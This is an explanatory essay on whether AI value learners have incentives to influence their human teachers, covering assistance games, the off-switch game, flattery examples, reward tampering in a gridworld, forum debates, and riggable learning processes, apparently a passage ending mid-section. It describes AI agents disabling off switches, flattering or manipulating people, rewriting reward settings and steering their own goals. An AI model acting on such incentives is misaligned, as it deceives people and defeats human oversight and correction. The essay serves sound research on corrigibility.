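# Does an AI that learns human values have reason to influence the humans it learns from?

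## What is an uncertain value learner, and why is it expected to accept correction?

A value learner is an AI agent that starts out unsure what the humans it serves want, and learns it from what they do. Any human behaviour can count as evidence, including an answer to a question, a rating, a correction or a request to shut down. More usually, a programmer writes an objective for a goal-directed machine and the machine maximises it, whether or not the programmer wrote what they meant. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with that warning and gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it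 up again.

A mistaken objective would be a smaller problem if someone could always switch the machine off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explains why this is in doubt by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot sent for coffee can foresee being shut down, it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody designed it to fear death.

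If an agent is unsure of its objective, a human reaching for its off switch gives it evidence about what the human wants. The agent may do better by allowing the shutdown than by preventing it. Russell and three colleagues proved a version of this in 2016.

### Being unsure of an objective

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. An ordinary agent has one. A value learner has a set of candidates, with a probability attached to each, and these starting probabilities are its prior. It also needs a model of how people behave: for each candidate, how probable is it that a human with those values would do this or that? That model is the likelihood. When the human does something, Bayes' rule combines the two. Writing θ for a candidate reward function,

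P(θ | signal) = P(signal | θ) × P(θ) ÷ P(signal)

where P(signal) is the sum of the products P(signal | θ) × P(θ) over all the candidates. Candidates that made the human's behaviour probable gain weight, and the others lose it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two Tetris shapes, one of which is an L. Two blocks already stand in a stack. For the L, the next block can go on top or at the side equally well, but for the other shape it has to go at the side. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that expects competent building gives this move probability 1 if the person wants the other shape and 1/2 if the person wants the L. Suppose the robot began with 0.3 on the other shape and 0.7 on the L. Multiplying these by the probabilities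 of the move gives 0.30 and 0.35, so its belief in the other shape rises to 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. The belief has moved in the right direction, but the robot still considers the L more likely and finishes it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that once such a robot assigns the L a probability above two thirds, no move by the person can stop it from building one. Their remedy changes the likelihood but not the prior. A robot that assumes the person chooses moves partly to be understood can identify the shape from a single placement. How much a correction changes the robot's beliefs therefore depends on both the prior and the likelihood, which the designer sets before the person acts. A bad choice of either can make a robot hard to correct even if it is designed to help.

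### The assistance game

The standard formal setting for a value learner is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in a shared world. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. They both try to maximise the expected sum of this reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

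Throughout the game, the robot's objective is to maximise the reward defined by the human's θ, whatever θ turns out to be. Only the robot's estimate of θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues again use coffee as an example. A robot that watches people in the morning should conclude that they want coffee and help them get some, but it should not end up wanting coffee itself. An agent of this type, which maximises the human's true reward function and uses signals only as evidence about it, is a direct learner.

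Their example with office supplies shows how much such an agent gains by learning. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. With no evidence and a uniform prior, the robot's average θ is 1/2, so 50 of each (worth 50) beats 90 of either (worth 45). Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot assumes people do this when θ is below 1/3. Its average θ falls to 1/6, which makes 90 staples worth 75. Suppose, similarly, that two paperclips signal a θ above 2/3 and one of each signals the middle third. Watching the human first then raises the robot's expected score from 50 to about 67.

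The human also has a reason to teach. A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples, so making two staples yields 1.02, while making one of each yields 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, without being written into the rules of the game.

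Developers have trained most chat assistants differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted approval. In an assistance game, θ sets the score, and a person's approval is only evidence about θ. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the change as treating the reward function as an unknown part of the environment, instead of learning it from ratings and then optimising the result. An agent that does this has a reason to ask before acting when it is unsure. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since fooling a rater does not increase the true reward. Their argument depends on the assistant having an accurate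 model of the human, which they call essential.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built one, an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The assistant isn't shown the plan for the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what to do. Human players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In one episode, it built the walls too tall. The player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the other extra blocks.

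In that example, the assistant treats a correction as evidence, though the stakes are low and no off switch is involved. In a side experiment in the same work, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding a more conventional assistant only for its own actions. They note that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can act instead.

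### The off-switch game

The result about shutdown comes from a very small assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, designed to isolate the question. The robot has a plan in hand. The plan is worth U to the human, and the robot doesn't know U. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the switch is one way to do this. The result is worth U.
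- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. The human then either lets the plan go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A rational human, in this game, allows the plan when U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise.

Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

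| The robot's move | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the incentive to defer is 4. This is the expected loss, from a 0.4 chance of losing 10, that the human's veto prevents.

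The first theorem of the off-switch game is the same arithmetic without the particular numbers. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where the plan is good (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad (here 0.4 × 10 = 4). Acting at once collects both and is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a rational human keeps the good cases and drops the bad ones, so it is worth G. It therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, and the incentive to defer, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as Δ, is the smaller of the two:

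Δ = min{G, L}

Neither G nor L can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both above zero and deferring is strictly better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, by which free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the human's choice reveals the one fact the robot lacks, whether U is above or below zero. The reasoning holds even when the robot is fairly confident in its plan. At 99 percent confidence in the +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. Deferring is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 4 to 0.1.

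Two ingredients do the work, and taking either one away shows why.

Uncertainty is one of them. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function may as well replace all the candidates with their average, and much AI research has taken this approach. In the example the average is +2, so an agent that did this would treat its plan as certainly worth 2 and a shutdown as a loss of 2. An agent certain that its plan is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a rational human, so any chance of a mistaken shutdown makes acting the better choice for it.

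The robot must also believe that the human's choice depends on U. Suppose it models the human as a coin toss, so that half of all plans go ahead regardless of merit. Deferring is then worth half the plan's expected value of 2, which is 1, and the robot does better by acting at once. A shutdown decided this way would interrupt the work without giving the robot any information about whether it was good. Earlier work on shutdown by Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a known utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot with a suitable belief has a positive reason to keep the switch working, because the human's choice gives it information about U.

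### What the theorem takes for granted

The game is deliberately bare, and the result rests on several assumptions. Some are explicit, and others sit in the payoff table.

- There is one round. The robot proposes once, the human decides once, and nothing that either does affects a later encounter.
- Feedback is free. A plan that goes ahead after a wait is worth as much as a plan carried out at once, and asking costs the human nothing.
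- The human is rational, and lets a plan through exactly when its value is not negative.
- The human is fully informed, and so knows what the plan will lead to. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that past analyses of assistance games had both players seeing the whole state of the world.
- The human's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flag this one themselves: with another source available, a robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.
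- The human's values stay fixed. In the original assistance game θ is drawn at the start and never moves.

The last of these has proved hard to give up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. Preferences can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. For the case where preferences may respond to earlier rounds, the paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

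Deference also depends on the agent's own beliefs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for deference as calibrated uncertainty about the objective and a human whose interventions are sufficiently rational signals of it. An agent is calibrated if, for example, the things it believes with probability 0.6 turn out to be true about 60 percent of the time. An overconfident agent in the off-switch game calculates correctly from the wrong probabilities, so it may conclude that it has nothing to gain by waiting.

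### Signals, decisions and values

In the off-switch game, the robot can influence the human only by bypassing them. An agent working among people can influence them in subtler ways, and these affect different things.

The learner can influence the signal, meaning the evidence that reaches it. It may choose which question to ask, choose what the human sees before answering, or alter a rating after the human has given it. Emmons and colleagues study the second case. They count an action as interfering with observations when another action would have given the human more information, with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward. A robot interferes in this sense if it describes its +10/−10 plan vaguely when a clear description would have had the same effects and reward. The switch still works and the human's values haven't changed, but the human's verdict now carries less information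 about the plan.

An AI can influence whether the human intervenes by disconnecting the switch, by finishing before anyone can reach it, or by talking the human out of using it. In the off-switch game, "act at once" represents all such actions that leave the human without a say. A value learner also treats a shutdown request as a signal of what the human wants, so influencing intervention overlaps with influencing the evidence it learns from. For example, a flattering account of its plan both distorts the evidence and makes a shutdown less likely. The two are still worth distinguishing, because an AI can stop a shutdown without misleading anyone, and can get misleading answers from people who never thought of intervening.

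The AI can also influence the values themselves. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and scores a point for every click. The system can find posts that suit the user's opinions, or it can show posts that change those opinions so that the user clicks more predictably. In the off-switch example, the equivalent would be to change a person's values so that the plan goes from being worth −10 to them to being worth +10. Nobody would have touched the switch, and the person's approval would be sincere, so checks on the honesty of feedback would find nothing wrong.

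People's values drift even without AI, so saying that a system changed them requires a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* uses as its baseline how a person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. Under the paper's working definition, the system has an incentive to push a person towards a particular reward function if the person would most likely end up with it under any optimal policy but most likely would not under the baseline.

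### What an incentive is

An agent has an incentive to influence something when doing so raises its expected score. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), the agent's decision must be able to affect the thing, and the thing must affect the score. Earlier definitions left out the first requirement, so under them a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

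In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the two requirements amount to a path from the decision through the thing to the score. For the recommender, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues test for an incentive by imagining that the user sees the same post but has the opinions a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system's influence on opinions affects its score.

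A path shows where an incentive could arise, but the incentive's direction depends on the numbers. In the off-switch game, the path runs from the robot's move through the human's choice to the outcome. In the +10/−10 example, the robot loses 4 points by bypassing the human, so it has an incentive to leave the human's choice alone. With a different human, or a robot with different beliefs, the same path can come with an incentive to interfere.

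Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, one that assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A real system may never discover that it can avoid shutdown, or its training may have left it with habits that do not maximise its specified score. A system can also break its own off switch by accident, even when it gains nothing from doing so.

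## If corrections are only evidence, why would an agent want to shape them?

Approval won by a trick has no value in itself to a direct learner, because the trick doesn't improve the plan. A stronger argument comes from probability theory. An agent that reasons consistently can't expect, before it acts, that its action will make it more confident that the human has some particular set of values, although it may end up more confident afterward.

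For value learners, the argument goes back to a 2011 paper by Dewey, which the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains. Dewey's agent scores each possible future using the beliefs about the reward function that it would have by then. In the post's example, a drone must deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone scored every delivery by its present, evenly split beliefs, the two destinations would look equally good, and finding out where the customer is would look like wasted effort. Finding out is worth a little effort only if the drone scores deliveries by the beliefs it would have afterwards.

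According to the post, Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a reward function as long as its distribution is well-behaved. If so, scoring the future by the agent's later beliefs should not reward it for acquiring convenient ones.

### Why a consistent agent cannot plan to persuade itself

Let a be something the agent might do, such as asking a question plainly or asking it with flattery, and let s be the human's response. Before acting, the agent can work out what it would believe after each response and average these beliefs, giving each the weight of its probability:

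Σ P(s | a) × P(θ | s, a)

The sum runs over all the responses. By Bayes' rule, the second factor equals P(s | θ, a) × P(θ) ÷ P(s | a). The two copies of P(s | a) cancel, which leaves

P(θ) × Σ P(s | θ, a)

The human is certain to respond in some way (silence counts), so the probabilities in this sum add up to 1. That leaves P(θ), the agent's present belief, which does not depend on the action. This property is called conservation of expected belief.

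Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a human values a plan. When the agent asks plainly, the human will approve with probability 0.9 if they value the plan and 0.2 if they don't. The chance of approval is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. After approval, the agent's probability that the human values the plan rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. After a refusal, it falls to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. The expected probability after asking is 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.5, the same as before.

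If the agent flatters the human first, the approval rates rise to 0.95 and 0.8. Approval becomes much more likely, with a probability of 0.875, but an agent that allows for the flattery learns less from approval. Its belief rises only to 0.54 after approval and falls to 0.2 after a refusal, so its average belief is still 0.5.

The result changes if the agent predicts the effect of flattery correctly but interprets the answer using the old rates. It expects approval with probability 0.875, which would take its belief that the plan is good to 0.82. Disapproval would take it to 0.11. Its expected belief is therefore 0.875 × 0.82 + 0.125 × 0.11, or 0.73. By its own calculation, flattery makes the plan more likely to be good.

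Suppose the plan is worth +10 if the human values it and −10 if not, and the agent carries it out only after approval.

| | Plain question | Flattery, allowed for | Flattery, answer read by the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.55 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Belief after approval | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Belief after refusal | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Average belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
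| Expected score, as the agent calculates it | 3.5 | 0.75 | 5.6 |

The consistent agent loses 2.75 by flattering, because flattery makes the answer it needs less reliable. It therefore has a positive reason to ask honestly. The inconsistent agent expects to gain 2.1 but actually gets the 0.75 in the middle column. It will flatter whenever a higher belief in the plan would raise the score it expects. If refusals raised that score instead, it would have the same kind of reason to be rude.

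The cancellation in the derivation requires the agent to use the same probabilities to predict a response and to interpret it, which the third column violates. It also requires that P(θ) not depend on the action. Stuart Armstrong's *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* explains this second requirement using pulsars. Nothing an agent does now can change its expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but a sufficiently powerful agent could change its estimate for next year by building or destroying pulsars. Conservation therefore protects human values only if the agent can't change them, as it can't change last year's number of pulsars.

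Even where it holds, conservation is a weak guarantee. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several actions that all respect it. The agent may ask casually, ask emphatically, or not ask. It may also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to say the opposite. A direct learner has a reason to avoid the random rewiring, since random answers give it no information. But an agent that knows about the reversal can recover the original answer and loses no information, so only some other part of its score, such as the chance that people object to the rewiring, would count against the reversal.

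### What a causal diagram can rule out

Conservation limits what an agent can expect to believe, but a human signal could also affect the agent's score by routes that don't involve belief. Researchers look for these routes using a causal influence diagram, in which solid arrows run from causes to effects, as in the recommender example. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its score and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows something when it decides. Researchers specify the probabilities separately.

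Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but the decision doesn't affect illness. The lecturer therefore has no incentive to use the decision to control who falls ill, however much illness affects attendance and results.

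Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can never establish that an incentive exists. An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. If students learn just as well at home, attendance makes no difference to the score, even though it lies on a path from the decision to the score. A path does show that some choice of numbers would produce an incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a result of this kind by showing how to fill in a diagram so that the agent's score depends entirely on the thing in question, which depends only on the agent's decision.

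The safety in such an argument thus depends entirely on the arrows missing from the causal diagram, and each missing arrow is a claim about the world that could be false. Statistics alone may not show whether it is. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only the diagram in each pair that reflects the full causal structure identifies the incentives correctly.

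The most useful rule for value learners applies when a signal affects the agent's score only through the agent's own later actions. The signal can then help the agent only by helping it choose those actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative about something else. The consistent agent in the flattery example is in this position, because approval doesn't improve the plan and is useful only for deciding whether to go ahead.

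### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare agents in a small gridworld, a kind of board on which an agent moves from square to square. This one contains rocks and diamonds, which the agent can push into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent observes a reward of

(diamond setting) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting) × (rocks in the goal area)

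Each of the two settings is +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. The board starts out mistakenly rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. When the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. When the agent stands on a setting's tile, that setting flips.

The first case is an agent that maximises the reward it observes and can get two rocks and one diamond into the goal area. If it leaves the settings alone, the two rocks earn it 2 per step. If it visits the user, who corrects the settings, the diamond earns it 1. If it avoids the user and flips the diamond setting, all three objects count in its favour, earning it 3, although that outcome is worth −1 by the user's standard. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal reward maximiser will set both values to +1 and collect everything. It therefore tampers both by avoiding a correction and by rewriting its objective.

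A direct learner in the same place is scored by what the user actually wants, which no tile on the board stores. Standing on the diamond tile would change a record without improving any outcome. If the learner knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers them. It would not learn from an untrustworthy source of corrections added to the board. The comparison covers agents that plan optimally, and Everitt and colleagues leave tests of practical learning algorithms to later work.

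### Three assumptions behind the direct learner's good behaviour

Everitt and colleagues generalize the example by showing that, under three assumptions, the only reason a direct learner can have to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about the user's true reward function. Each assumption is that a particular arrow is missing from the causal diagram, and each excludes situations that are easy to find outside a gridworld.

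- **The data do not affect the world directly.** They may do so only through what the agent does after seeing them. A customer's rating breaks this assumption if a manager reads it and decides whether to keep the service running, since the agent then gains from a good rating that teaches it nothing. An off switch breaks it too. A press is evidence of what the human wants, but it also stops the robot. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a direct learner will accept shutdown, which is why the off-switch game needs an argument of its own.
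- **The data carry no information about how the world will develop.** In the diagram, no arrow runs from the user's values to the state of the world. This excludes people who act on their values where the agent can't see it. If a client's answers also reveal what the client is about to buy, a trading agent has a reason to seek the answers that best predict purchases. Those may not be the ones that best reveal what the client wants.
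- **The reward does not depend on the data.** Consent is a natural exception. A patient may want an operation only on condition that they have agreed to it. Their agreement is then part of what makes the outcome good, and an agent has a reason to obtain it as well as to learn from it. An assistant that scores points for approval breaks the assumption more crudely.

In the proof, the first and third assumptions imply that every path from the data to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, so the information rule applies. The second implies that the data are informative only about the user's values. Everitt and colleagues write that a parallel set of assumptions, for another design, "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling" and may not hold fully in many contexts.

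The agent's remaining incentive is to learn more, which is usually welcome but could also lead it to interrogate people against their will.

### A likelihood that data cannot correct

The direct learner also needs a likelihood, which the flattery example supplied as four approval rates. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent in the world cannot learn these rates from data within its own model, because it never observes the user's true reward function. It sees approvals but not which ones came from people who valued the plan, so the designer has to specify the likelihood.

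Comparing two models of the human illustrates the difficulty. In the first, people approve of plans they value with probability 0.9 and of plans they don't with probability 0.2. In the second, these rates are reversed, as they might be for someone who habitually says the opposite of what they mean. If the prior probability that the human values a plan is 0.5, the probability of approval is 0.55 under both models. After an approval, the probability that the human values the plan is 0.82 for an agent using the first model and 0.18 for an agent using the second. More approvals and refusals in the same proportions would fit both models equally well, however many the agent observed. A designer knows from experience of people that the second model is absurd, but the agent lacks this experience unless somebody builds it in.

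The usual way to build it in is Boltzmann rationality, which models a person's choices as noisy. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, so people mostly pick what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving the likelihood from such a model when the signals are the user's own actions. Everitt and colleagues object that the model does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

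The flattery example shows how badly it can fail. Suppose that approving is the better choice for people who value the plan and refusing is better for those who don't. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person never chooses the worse of two options with probability above one half, however noisy they are. Yet flattered people who don't value the plan approve 80 percent of the time. No noise level can reproduce this, so an agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality will attribute too many of those approvals to real liking.

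Assuming Boltzmann rationality also causes problems when the data is honest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can generally infer only which action the learner prefers in each situation. The stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality lets the observer recover the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. But according to the paper, Boltzmann rationality ignores the limits of human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

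A bad likelihood made the block-building robot hard to correct, and it can also lead a direct learner to ignore a correction entirely because it judges the correction uninformative. Ignoring a false update is right, but a learner with a bad likelihood may also ignore a true one. Everitt and colleagues note that another design, which optimises the reward function the user would have given under a harmless policy, avoids having to specify a likelihood but requires other assumptions.

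### Human words as truth or as evidence

Most of these points came up earlier, in a dispute on the forums where researchers first discussed value learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) set out conditions under which some types of agent have a motive to influence the values they acquire. Critics replied that only a badly designed agent would do so.

Armstrong's standard example, from *Cake, or death!*, is an agent that gives equal probability to two reward functions. One awards a point for each cake it gives people, and the other awards a point for each death. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer beforehand which reward function is correct. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking has an expected value of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points. It therefore asks, because causing three deaths without asking has an expected value of only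 1.5 points.

Suppose the agent then works out that the programmer will answer "cake". Asking is now worth only 1 point, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because this agent changes its mind when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one. So it doesn't ask, and causes the deaths. A consistent agent would have chosen cake as soon as it could predict the reply.

*Learning values versus indifference*, another of Armstrong's posts, puts the problem in a formula. Let v be the reward function for cakes and w the one for deaths, and let I(cake) be 1 if the human answers "cake" and 0 otherwise, with I(death) defined in the same way. The agent maximises

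U = v × I(cake) + w × I(death)

Deaths are easier to produce than cakes, so the agent gains by getting the human to say "death". One reader replied that the agent has this incentive only "because it's treating human word as truth, rather than as evidence". The reader compared the agent to an AI that learns about morality from button presses. That AI will press its own buttons if it takes the presses to be identical to morality, but not if it regards morality as one of several possible causes of a press.

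The reply is right about this formula, in which the human's answer enters the score directly. The direct-learning result excludes this dependence of reward on data. But such an agent need not be irrational. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* describes a child who wants a cookie, expects a parent to forbid it and therefore takes it without asking. If taking the cookie is worth 1 to the child when nobody has forbidden it and −1 when somebody has, the child's choice is rational. Armstrong objects that whether stealing is wrong should not depend on whether one has asked.

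In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong argued that even in an assistance game, an agent that assumes humans are perfectly rational could force them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that no Bayesian agent would behave like this. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that people never misreport what they like, and it could make someone say that they like death. The agent would believe the statement only if it didn't know it had caused it, but an agent that doesn't know it affects what people say has no reason to try to change what they say. Christiano could see the manipulation arising only if a designer directly specified how the agent updates on what it observes, instead of giving it a model, or if the agent's model made human values a consequence of its own actions.

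Jessica Taylor, another participant, worked through the case of an agent deciding whether to give a person heroin. The agent believes with probability 0.4 that the person likes heroin, which would make giving it to them worth +5, and with probability 0.6 that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. It also believes that people correctly report whether they like heroin 80 percent of the time, whether or not they have had it. Giving the drug has an expected value of −1, and the agent would learn just as much by asking first, so it doesn't give the person the drug.

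Taylor then described an agent that would want to shape corrections. It uses one model to predict what people will say and another to infer what they value. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone who has had heroin will ask for more. The second still treats this request as an 80 percent reliable report, which raises the probability that the person likes heroin from 0.4 to 0.73 and the expected value of giving it from −1 to about +2.3. The flattery example works the same way. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated such a design, and Christiano found the use of two models "already quite weird".

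The likelihood problem suggests how an agent could end up with two models unintentionally. A system that learns from experience will get better at predicting how flattery changes what people say, because it can observe what they say. It can't observe what they value, so its rule for interpreting their words stays as the designer wrote it. RLHF has a similar division, with one model that predicts approval and another that answers. Approximation is another likely source of trouble. *Value learners & wireheading* calls exact value learners of Dewey's kind computationally unrealistic and finds that approximations don't preserve their good properties well. The post proposes testing any practical design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and checking whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected score.

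Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction and said that the problem needed only one bad assumption. If someone orders a person at gunpoint to say they are perfectly happy, an agent with a sensible model of people will conclude that the person is lying, but an agent that assumes people always act rationally will conclude that the person likes being threatened. Once this second agent can predict what people would say at gunpoint, it already believes that they would enjoy the experience, so it doesn't need to persuade itself of anything, and its expected belief stays constant from then on.

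Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the likelihood is already wrong before the agent acts. The two sides disagreed less on this point than it seemed. Christiano thought that an agent with a single causal model of human values and behaviour would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but he was also "skeptical that it will be possible" to build such a model.

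## When can a learning process be steered, and what does the agent then do?

Armstrong and Christiano were arguing about agents with specific faults. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) used mathematics to ask, of any rule by which an agent learns its reward function, whether the agent's own behaviour can influence the result. "Online" means that the agent learns what to maximise and maximises it over the same period, so human answers count towards its score while it can still affect them.

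### Rules that turn histories into goals

The agent and its environment take turns for a fixed number of steps. The agent acts, observes something and acts again, and each reward function, R, scores the full record at the end, the complete history h. A learning process, written ρ, is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is very permissive. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, describes a coin lying on a rock. Suppose an agent will adopt one goal if it last saw heads and another if it last saw tails. It starts at 50-50 and updates on what it sees, which looks like ordinary inference, but it can also turn the coin over. This still counts as a learning process under the definition, so distinguishing it from real learning requires further conditions.

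The paper's running example is a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and then adopts the matching reward function. Banking is the easier goal to do well at: R_B pays 10 and R_D pays 1, whichever parent the child asked. Like Dewey's agent, the child judges a plan by the reward function it will have at the end:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

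Here π is the policy (the plan for what to do in each situation), and ξ is the prior over possible environments. The outer sum is over histories, and the inner sum is over reward functions.

A process is uninfluenceable when some fact about the environment settles the reward function and the history only informs the agent about that fact. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment μ, such that for every history

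P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

with the sum running over environments. The agent's actions matter only to the second factor. They can change how much it knows about its environment, but not which environment it is in.

Being unriggable is a weaker condition. It concerns the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with. (One can average reward functions like any other tables of numbers, so half of R_B plus half of R_D pays 5.5 here.) A process is unriggable if

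Σ P(h | π, ξ) × e(h), where e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R

comes out the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. This is conservation of expected belief, imposed as a requirement on the learning rule. A process that fails it is riggable.

The child's rule never changes, but its classification depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The process is |
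|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree, there is nothing to learn, and the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

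In the middle row, each parent gives each answer half the time, so the child can't shift the average. But no rule η can be behind the process. BD is the environment in which the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", and BB, DB and DD are named the same way. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is certain of R_B but can't tell BB from BD, so η would have to assign R_B to BD. A child who hears "doctor" from the father is certain of R_D but can't tell DD from BD, so η would have to assign R_D to BD, which contradicts the first assignment.

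Ryan Carey, who was lead author on *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, guessed in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) that in an uninfluenceable process the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while in an unriggable one the effects only have to average zero. The example of the child fits this well. In BD, switching from the mother to the father changes the career from banker to doctor, and in DB it does the reverse. The two cases are equally probable, so the effects average zero.

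### Losing at chess on purpose

Effects that cancel on average can still be worth a lot to the agent. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays White and scores 1 if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and scores 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable.

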